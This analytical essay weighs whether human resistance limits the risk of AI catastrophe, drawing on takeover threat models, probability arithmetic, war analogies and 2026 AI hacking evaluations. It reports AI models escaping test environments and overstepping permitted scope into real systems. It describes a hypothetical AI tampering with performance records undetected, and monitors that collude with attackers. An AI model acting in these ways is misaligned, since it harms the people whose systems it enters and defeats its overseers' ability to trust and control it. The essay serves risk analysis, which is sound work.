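# Does an AI catastrophe require beating humans who fight back?

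## The claim that human opposition limits AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe here means an event in which AI systems kill people on a vast scale, drive humanity extinct, or permanently take away its ability to control its own future. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes views ranging from those of a vocal group who expect extinction by default to those of critics who doubt that the danger is large enough to worry about.

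Much of the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using software tools. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Misalignment can come from an ordinary mistake in training. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles collecting them. A much more capable agent with a faulty goal might seek money, computing power and protection from shutdown, since these help with almost any goal. It might get them because it is far better than people at the relevant tasks, because such agents are cheap to copy and so become numerous, or because people hand power to useful machines.

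One sceptical reply grants that agents are now very capable at software and research, and still denies that they could cause a catastrophe, because people would fight back. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI agents are strongest where they can check their results and nobody resists them.
2. They are weaker against opponents who adapt.
3. A catastrophe requires an AI to keep winning against such opponents.
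4. So this weakness caps the risk.

Adaptive opposition here means resistance by people who notice what an AI is doing and change their behaviour to stop it. A contested step is a step in a plan that can succeed only by defeating people who are trying to stop it at that moment. The adversarial bound is the conclusion that AI's weakness against adapting opponents limits how much harm it can do.

Parts of the argument are easy to find in separate works. In an essay for the AI newsletter Latent Space, Ankit treats reasoning about opponents who react as a skill that AI has yet to master. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) draws on war to argue that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to capable enemies, though he is writing about states using AI against other states.

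Premise 2 compares an AI's performance against live opponents with its own performance at tasks like programming, so it may be true of an AI that still beats its opponents. A chess grandmaster, similarly, may play draughts less well than chess and beat most people at both. The word "caps" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an AI can't cause some harms however often it tries, or only that it is unlikely to cause them on any one attempt. The premises, if true, support the second, weaker reading. What follows is mainly about premise 3, because if a catastrophe involved few contested steps, the sceptic's other premises would be irrelevant even if true.

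### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

The word "catastrophe" in premise 3 covers three outcomes that may call for quite different numbers of wins.

An AI may be able to cause a catastrophe even if humans eventually defeat it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and uses "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to threaten that. This requires less than a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala also explains why an AI might attack without any such lead. If it expects a rival system to move first, it may accept poor odds now because waiting would make them worse. Society might then contain it, but only after hundreds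 of millions of deaths.

Causing human extinction is harder than controlling a living population in one respect, because the attempt fails if any group that can rebuild survives. Researchers at the policy institute RAND have studied this difficulty. Extinction is easier in another respect, because nobody is left to resist afterwards.

Permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, leaves people alive who could regroup and try again. An AI that seized control by force might have to keep defeating them for decades. But there might be no contest at all if people lost their influence as AI replaced them step by step, a process called gradual disempowerment. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung counts extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment. That is reasonable, since extinction also ends humanity's ability to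 steer its future, but it is better to separate the two when asking how many times an AI would have to defeat human opposition.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the most important decisions, against or without human consent. This definition leaves open how many people die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses a narrower definition, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals they largely honour. Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess there is that such a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a higher share of people, because it would find it harder to secure control without killing them. Failed attempts could also kill many. Opposition strong enough to make takeover difficult could therefore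 make an attempt deadlier. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees about the spread of outcomes, arguing that because people would fight back, the likely results are either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

### When AI power takes power from people

An AI can become powerful without taking anything from anyone. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the money the cure brings in, and patients gain power-to as well. But when someone gains illegitimate power over another person, that person always loses power. The usual argument that AI would seek power concerns power-to, so it does not by itself show that people would lose power.

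Bales finds two reasons an AI might want power over people: to use their labour or to keep them from interfering. Seeking that power makes sense only if the AI is strong enough to control people, but not so strong that their labour is worthless to it and their resistance harmless. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade, which is far from certain, since war often harms even the victor.

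The other argument is that an AI might take resources people need, such as land, money or energy, or make the world less hospitable to them. This argument doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because the AI need not fear people or want anything from them. It depends largely on whether the AI's goals are what Bales calls broadly scoped, meaning that they extend over long periods and large scales. A system with modest goals would need few resources, but one that always wants more might leave too little for everyone else.

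Catastrophes also differ in what people lose. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for the loss of their capacity to build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" for the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity no longer has a say over nearly everything in this case, but AI systems need not have defeated it in a conflict.

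This matters for premise 3 because active domination, which means making people act against their will, is close to a contest by definition. An AI could acquire resources without a contest, at least until the shortage begins to hurt people and they object. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, finds the existing case for expecting it speculative, and leaves the matter unsettled. The worried side therefore has to show more than that AI will become powerful, while the sceptic has to show that getting from powerful AI to human loss would involve a fight.

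### What opposition needs in order to work

People can have every reason to resist an AI and still fail to do so effectively. Their opposition can stop the AI only if five conditions hold. The list of conditions is a way of sorting the cases and does not come from a published source.

1. People notice that something is happening.
2. They understand who or what is responsible.
3. Enough of them agree to act.
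4. They have the means to stop it.
5. They act in time.

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers and is earning money there. To stop it, somebody at the hosting company has to notice that the account looks odd. They have to work out that an AI is behind it and not an ordinary fraudster, or they will pursue the wrong suspect. The company, the police and perhaps a foreign government then have to agree to cut off a paying customer, and somebody must be able to reach the machines. All of this has to happen before the agent moves elsewhere. A failure at any step leaves the agent running, even if every other step succeeds.

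Proposed routes to catastrophe that avoid a long fight remove one or more of these conditions. A sudden attack leaves no time to respond. Quiet preparation keeps people from noticing the threat. If an AI has human allies, its opponents may be unable to agree, or its allies may already control some of the means of resistance. A first strike could destroy those means. With gradual disempowerment, people might see what was happening but find no culprit to blame and no obvious moment to refuse.

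### The arithmetic of contested steps

The sceptic's intuition has simple mathematics behind it. If a plan has ten contested steps and the AI wins each with a probability of 80%, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. That is a poor return on being a strong favourite in every single contest. (All these percentages are illustrations. Nobody has measured them.)

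If only two of the ten steps are contested and the AI's skill against opponents is unchanged, it still succeeds at each of those two 80% of the time. Each of the other eight, which might be renting computers or writing software, succeeds 98% of the time because nobody is trying to stop it. The whole plan then has about a 54% chance of working (0.8² × 0.98⁸).

A long list of requirements therefore says little until one knows how many of them involve resistance. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw the route to disaster as a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that combine to produce a failure. Six conditions must all hold. Only two of them, that containment fails and that nothing deters the AI, are about anyone or anything holding it back. The rest concern whether such an AI is possible, whether people build it, and whether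 its goals turn out to be safe. (The single entry "containment fails" could of course conceal many separate fights.)

The same style of reasoning has been used before in the study of nuclear terrorism. Kwok recounts how the political scientist John Mueller, a critic of alarm about such attacks, drew on Michael Levi's list of 20 steps that a group would have to complete to detonate a nuclear device. Failure at any step would end the plot. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all 20 would be about 1%.

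Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of passing that step given that the plan has passed all the earlier ones. People tend to forget this or adjust too little. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the error with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to survive six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. His success in the early stages was evidence that the opposition was weaker than Silver had thought.

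The outcomes of an AI's contests could be correlated in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI outclasses its opponents. If it does, it wins each contested step 98% of the time, and if it does not, 62%. The average is still 80%, but the ten-step plan succeeds about 41% of the time instead of 11%. Almost all of those successes occur when the AI outclasses its opponents.

Dependence between contests can just as easily lower the AI's chances, since each contest may teach the defenders something or bring in new ones. If the chance of winning starts at 80% and falls by five percentage points at every step, the ten-step plan succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to fixed step-by-step probabilities because intelligent adversaries respond to what the other side does. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists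 hijacked fewer planes but turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed a similar number of people. Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. They advise using such models to find out where people disagree and not trusting the final number.

Repeated attempts, however, make success more likely. An AI, or many AIs, that could make ten independent tries at the plan with an 11% chance would succeed at least once about 68% of the time. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reports a similar calculation by the investor Warren Buffett, in which a 10% chance of nuclear terrorism each year comes to almost 100% over 50 years if the yearly risk stays the same. This reasoning is open to the opposite mistake to Silver's. The forum post *Disjunctive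 arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that anyone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many possible routes and adds them up can make almost any event look likely.

Ten tries help an AI much less if they share a weakness. In the example of the even bet, an AI that is the weaker side stays weaker on every attempt, so ten tries raise the overall chance of success from 41% to only about 54%, whereas independent tries would raise it above 99%. The 68% figure also assumes that failure neither ends the attempts nor alerts the defenders. An AI that fails in secret may get its other nine chances, but if it fails in public, its developer may shut it down and governments may search for its copies.

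## Why opponents who adapt are hard to beat

People can sometimes beat a much more intelligent opponent by making their choices impossible to predict. Armies quickly learn to do this by using what game theorists call mixed strategies, which means choosing among several plans partly at random so that no single enemy plan is sure to defeat them. This is why Weisiger, a political scientist, expects even a perfect intelligence to be defeated often in war, and to suffer losses even when it wins.

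### A guessing game

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two roads into a city and tosses a coin to decide which. The attacker picks a road and gets in if it is unguarded. However intelligent the attacker is, and however much it knows about the defender's training, habits and past decisions, it wins half the time, because it can't work out how the coin landed. If it has to win five such games in a row, it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

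Randomising protects the defender against a clever attacker, but not against one with enough soldiers to use both roads at once, who always gets in. An AI that could run many copies of itself might have such resources. If there are n roads and the defender guards k of them, chosen at random, an attacker that uses one road gets through with probability (n − k)/n. With ten roads and three of them guarded, that probability is 70%, and the attacker gets through five times in a row about 17% of the time.

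Cleverness matters again if the defender's choices are not truly random. A commander who guards the northern road 70% of the time, because it seems more important, will lose 70% of the games to an attacker who notices this and goes south. Acting on a random choice can also reveal it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon points out that no AI could anticipate a general who privately tossed coins to choose a line of attack, at least until the order went out. After that, an AI that could read the army's messages would know where the attack was coming.

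An inventive attacker might also find a road that the defender doesn't know about. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers this possibility in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Standard game theory assumes that both players know all the available moves. Barak argues that a much more intelligent player may be able to predict its opponent's strategy, though not any random choices, and may have moves that the opponent has never thought of. The 50% limit in the guessing game therefore holds only if the defender knows all the roads and keeps the coin toss secret, and the attacker can't use both roads at once.

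### Lessons from war

Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come, so the Allies sent troops into the Low Countries while the German army advanced through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood this sooner and sent those troops to the Ardennes instead, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AI might have been able to identify the best gamble available, but that it would still have been risky.

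The gamble succeeded, though, and it depended heavily on one deception that lasted long enough. The example shows that a bold plan can fail if the other side works it out in time, but not that a conqueror has to outwit an alert opponent again and again.

A slower war gives defenders more of an advantage. Modern firepower can destroy any force that gathers in one place, so armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the whole battle might find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be very heavy. Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots, at least when an army first uses it, and its enemies to look for them.

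Weisiger argues that opponents could adapt even to an AI that coordinated a swarm of drones faster than any human staff could respond. He points to Ukraine, where each innovation has led to others that limit its effects. As drones became more important, both sides invested in jamming equipment and simple netting to stop them. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. Few machines survive for long on the battlefield, so an army that depends on them can keep fighting only as fast as it can replace them.

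Weisiger thinks an AI would be most likely to far outperform people on computer networks. Even there, he expects existing precautions to help, especially air gaps, which keep a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. He sees no reliable way for an AI to get around air gaps. He also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try.

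Fearon argues that even if air gaps kept an AI from reaching the computers that control a country's nuclear weapons, it might try to brainwash or extort the people who run them, or the country's leaders. He doesn't know what anyone could do in that case, and adds that nuclear weapons might then not be among the five worst problems. More broadly, he complains that if people may imagine an AI with any power consistent with physics, no defence is worth discussing. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do, such as predicting next week's lottery numbers or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months later.

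The same limits apply to large attacks. Fearon argues that destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. This is one of the better arguments for the adversarial bound. An AI attacking humanity could rehearse parts of its plan, such as breaking into a computer, but not the whole world's reaction. Its intelligence would help less the more its plan depended on that reaction.

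### From rival states to a hostile AI

Fearon and Weisiger both write about rival states, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security for their own purposes. Some of Fearon's and Weisiger's arguments apply to such systems much better than others.

Unpredictability still helps against an AI, since people can make choices at random as easily as they can against an army. Resupply might be an even bigger problem for an AI than for a state, because people own the factories, power stations and mines. An AI that started an open war without controlling any of these would struggle to replace what it lost. It would be in a much better position if it had acquired them peacefully beforehand.

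Ukraine's experience applies only partly to a conflict with an AI. Each side could study the other's drones because the war went on for years and both sides kept using them. People would have the same chance to learn from an AI that attacked openly and repeatedly, but would learn much less from one that attacked once.

How evenly matched the two sides are also matters. Weisiger's pessimism about decisive victory applies mostly to wars between advanced militaries. By contrast, he thinks the Iraq War of two decades ago showed that an army unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite one, and he expects AI to widen the gap between such armies. Whether his argument is reassuring about a hostile AI depends partly on which of these armies humanity would resemble.

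Nuclear deterrence carries over least well from states to AIs. Fearon's example of deterrence between states is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it could destroy some of an invader's cities. An AI has no cities, and though it may run in data centres, these are in human countries, so a government that bombed them might kill its own citizens or start a war with a neighbour. An AI might also not want to invade anywhere.

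Fearon himself worries most about attackers who could kill many people without defeating an army. He thinks advanced AI would make biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones, easier for individuals and small groups to obtain. If a terrorist with an AI assistant is a serious danger for this reason, the difficulty of winning a war is little reason to feel safe from an AI trying to cause mass death.

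Weisiger's last argument is that military victory doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had plenty of military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the form of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI-written propaganda would have solved the problem, because no message, however well worded, makes people act against their core interests. Propaganda could even backfire, since people might resist harder if they came to believe that an AI had written any message favouring the enemy.

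This is a serious obstacle for an AI that needs people to obey it. But an AI that wants to kill people doesn't need their obedience, and one with machines to do its work needs it less. The Americans lost because they struggled to get Afghans and Iraqis to run their countries in a particular way. An AI that only wanted people out of its way wouldn't need to do that.

### Does intelligence help with long plans?

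Even when no opponent acts at random, the future gets harder to predict the further ahead one looks. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman (2022) therefore argue that intelligence will help AI much less in long-range strategy than in fields like engineering. By "3-dimensional chess" they mean strategies too intricate for people to follow.

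They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal is to produce something people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. A long-term goal, such as making a company more valuable over a decade, requires a strategy whose value becomes clear only after someone has carried it out. Taking over the world would be a long-term goal.

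For AI to escape human control, Barak and Edelman argue, two hypotheses would have to be true:

1. Some powerful AI systems will have long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, AI systems with long-term goals will completely dominate those without them.

They accept the first for the sake of argument but doubt the second. They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would have to defeat future people, not today's, and future people will have powerful short-term AI to write their software, look for weaknesses in their defences and advise them. If these tools are nearly as useful as an AI with plans of its own, the hostile AI has no decisive advantage.

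Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because of an analogy with forecasting. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb such as the average for the time of year. They expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If they are right, an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one than an AI engineer would have over a human engineer.

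Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies the theory of chaotic systems. A chaotic system that stays within fixed limits eventually loses all trace of where it started, so nobody can plan its distant future. But wealth and technology are nowhere near their limits. Both have kept growing over long periods, and an agent can plan to have more of them without predicting any particular event. If one side's resources grow by 10% a year and its rival's by 5%, and they start level, the first will have about four times as much after 30 years. (The growth rates are only an illustration.)

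Barak answered that such trends are real, but that simple rules capture them about as well as complicated ones, and the rest is noise. This reasonably defends the claim about intricate strategies. It is less useful for putting a limit on catastrophe, because "get money and computers, then use them to get more" is a simple rule. An AI could follow it better than people do just by being better at the short tasks involved. People might notice and stop it, but then the limit would come from their resistance, not from the unpredictability of the distant future.

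### What the data on executives show

Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence from the cognitive tests, scored from 1 to 9, that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who became doctors had scored 7.4 on average, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from roughly the top 0.1% of the population in such tests, and they don't.

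Selection can make a necessary trait look unimportant. Suppose a job requires someone in the top 10% for each of three unrelated traits: intelligence, persistence and getting on with people. Only one person in a thousand qualifies. But the typical person who does will be only in the top 5% for intelligence, because half of the top 10% are above that point and half below. Someone who looked only at the test scores might conclude that intelligence wasn't very important, even though nobody could get the job without it.

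Chief executives seem to need a mixture of traits. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) examined army test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% on a combined measure that also included height and a psychologist's assessment of character. The character assessment was the best predictor of who became a chief executive. Cognitive ability mattered more in larger companies, which fits Barak and Edelman's own figures, where average scores rise from 5.8 for heads of the smallest companies to 6.7 for heads of the largest.

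Barak and Edelman argue that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if this made the companies better off. Another finding by Adams and colleagues gives this argument some support. For every head of a large company, they counted more than a hundred managers who had a better combination of traits than the median head but didn't get such a job in the seven years they studied. Talent of this kind is evidently not scarce.

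That may well be true of the candidates companies can choose from, who are all human. None of them could read every document a large company produces or consider thousands of options in an afternoon. The figures also show who gets the job, not how well they do it. Inferring a limit on AI from the Swedish data requires assuming that the best human strategists are already close to the best possible, which the data can't test.

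### Plans that need no grand strategy

Barak and Edelman picture a takeover as a huge project, which might involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected. An AI that was no better than people at running such projects would have good reason to avoid them. It could choose a short, simple plan that relied on whatever it did best, such as breaking into large numbers of computers and using them to run more copies of itself.

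Barak and Edelman predict that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. These are short-term skills in their sense, because one can check the result without waiting years. But an AI would also need these skills to disable a power grid or design a pathogen. So intelligence might be very useful in an attack that takes a week, even if it helps little with planning decades ahead.

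Barak has since discussed, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, the OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, whose summarized reasoning ran to 125 pages. He takes this as clear evidence that the model can conceive and execute long-term plans. By the standards of the 2022 essay, however, a proof is a short-term product, since a mathematician can check it as soon as it is finished. Also, nobody was trying to stop the model from finding it. The proof shows that AI can sustain a long argument, which an attacker would also have to do, but it is little evidence of how well AI can plan against people who react.

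### Humans aided by AI

Barak and Edelman's most important point may be that defenders can use AI too. If AI can find weaknesses in software, people can use it to find and repair them first. It might also help them prove mathematically that important programs do what they should, which would rule out many attacks. Imagining a superhuman AI against people with today's tools therefore overstates the AI's advantage. Barak and Edelman suggest imagining two rival firms instead, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

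Chess is a cautionary example for such partnerships. Barak and Edelman recall that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since chess programs became much stronger with AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner had nothing left to add. In a real conflict, people would still decide what their side was fighting for, but they would have to trust their AI if it did nearly all of the work.

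A city can control crime because most people, including most of the police, would rather live without it. If AI systems became far better than people at short tasks, people would need AI to notice and contain other AI systems that misbehaved. Prevention would be harder if misalignment were common, because some of the AI guards might have goals of their own and join the systems they were meant to contain.

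Keeping the defenders' AI to short-term tasks might not prevent this. Suppose a company rewards an AI for software that performs well in its first hour of use. The AI might learn to tamper with the records that measure performance. When the company discovers this weeks later, it trains the AI not to do it again. The AI might then stop tampering, or it might learn to tamper only in ways the company would never discover. In the second case, it has learned to care about what happens weeks later, so the company has given a long-term goal to an AI it wanted only for short-term tasks. Companies do have a strong reason to prevent this, since false records would hurt them, much as employee fraud does. But if the tampering seems to stop after more training, a company could easily believe it has solved the problem when it hasn't.

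Barak's later essays put more weight on conditions like these. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks humanity would be doomed if the only superintelligence wanted to destroy it. But if many people had superintelligent AI and most of it worked for the defenders, he thinks they could keep order much as police forces and armies do now.

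Barak also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. It is much harder to kill a thousand people in one terrorist attack than to kill the same number in many small ones. This seems right for bombs and guns but less so for a contagious disease, which spreads without further effort by the attacker. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, at least in the long run, but he is less sure about biological weapons. He also describes society's lack of readiness for AI as the worst news in the field.

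He is most encouraged that AI systems have shown little sign of scheming or of colluding with one another, so developers can use some of them to monitor others. He calls the failures of current systems "bounded misalignment", meaning that the systems may misread an instruction or cheat at a task, but they don't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated. He can't rule out that more capable systems will start to scheme, and he warns that their misalignment would then be hard even to measure.

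How much protection several monitors provide depends largely on whether they fail independently. If three monitors each have a 20% chance of missing an attack and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. But if all three are colluding with the attacker, adding three more of the same kind doesn't help.

The same problem affects the balance of power that Barak relies on. Suppose defenders control 80% of the world's computing power and a hostile AI controls 20%. If the AI systems running on half of the defenders' computing power change sides, the hostile AI will have 60% and the defenders 40%, even though it hasn't built or stolen any chips.

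## How AI agents perform with and without live opponents

A company can protect its computer network with defences that stay the same during an attack, such as up-to-date software and strict limits on who can log in, and with staff who watch for intruders and throw them out. The most striking hacking results of 2026 come from tests with good fixed defences but no staff defending the network. They support premise 1 of the sceptic's argument, that AI agents are strongest where nobody resists them. Premise 2, that agents are weaker against opponents who adapt, needs evidence from settings with live opponents.

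### Good locks, no guards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can break into them. The hardest network, Zero Energy, imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, even though its builders had planted no weaknesses in it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

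The models had an objective but no instructions on how to reach it, and they did original security research along the way. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). They are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs used the same one. A mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and repeating the test doesn't correct for that. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most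 organisations rely on.

The most important omission for the sceptic's argument is a security team. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A model could fail and try new approaches for hours without anyone cutting its connection or changing a password.

AI agents have improved quickly against targets like this. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard, that would mean succeeding at each about 96% of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it too, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that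 this network had no active defences either.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

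AI agents still fail some security tests. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, describes trials on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Official danger thresholds also focus on static defenses. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level of concern, if, among other possibilities, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets", meaning well-secured systems, when given only a high-level goal. A model could therefore reach this level without ever having faced an alert defender.

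### A code that could not change

Mathematics is an even more passive target than a network. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

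For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

This is close to an ideal case for premise 1, because a researcher can pick a key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. But another result from the same project took much longer to check. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. The model had at first dismissed the problem as impossible to improve on, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something new. So the agents could succeed without quick checking by people, but they still relied on people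 who wanted them to succeed.

HAWK's designers could not alter the scheme while the model was working on it, because they didn't know about the attack. Anthropic told them in June and published the result on July 28, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Someone with hostile aims would have kept the discovery secret.

### Break-ins at real organisations

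Real organisations have people defending them as well as technical barriers, so attacks on them come closer to the test the sceptic wants. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several such attacks, though the consultancy sells cyber defence and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The first on the list is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. Anthropic said hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them.

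Anthropic also stopped the campaign. Over about ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The hackers' agents were running on Anthropic's computers, so the company could cut them off. This would be harder to do to an AI that ran on its own hardware, or on rented machines whose owner suspected nothing.

Booz Allen's other cases from 2026 involved less human direction. In July an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-August suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country.

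Some agents have broken into real systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. A much broader search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

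AISI had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

These incidents show that agents can get into systems that somebody owns and presumably wants to protect. They show much less about how agents perform against live opponents, since an intruder that finishes before anyone notices hasn't faced one. People have to notice an attack before they can fight it effectively, and in the January case nobody noticed for about seven months. We also can't calculate a success rate from the known cases, because companies have little reason to announce every attack they block.

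### Customers, diplomats and Go players

Other trials gave people a chance to respond, and agents did badly in some of them. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving some items away, and that the shop lost money.

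*The Wall Street Journal* tried a later version in its newsroom and reported the results in December 2025. Its reporters set out to exploit the agent, persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, and left it with a loss of more than $1,000.

An agent can fail in this way even if it nearly always makes the right decision. If it refuses 98% of unreasonable requests and customers make 100 of them, the chance that it refuses them all is only about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). Once a customer finds an argument that works, others can copy it. Repeated attempts help the people here, although they help an AI attacker in other settings.

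The shops are still weak evidence about a hostile AI. Both trials used models from 2025, which later models have far surpassed, and the agents were trying to please their customers. An AI that wanted to harm people would have less reason to give in to polite requests. Even with a hostile AI, though, people who can probe it repeatedly may find weaknesses that its developers didn't know about. AI that works for the defenders can become a target too. *The Jerusalem Post* reported in November 2026 that the hackers who had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the month before had hijacked one of its AI tools.

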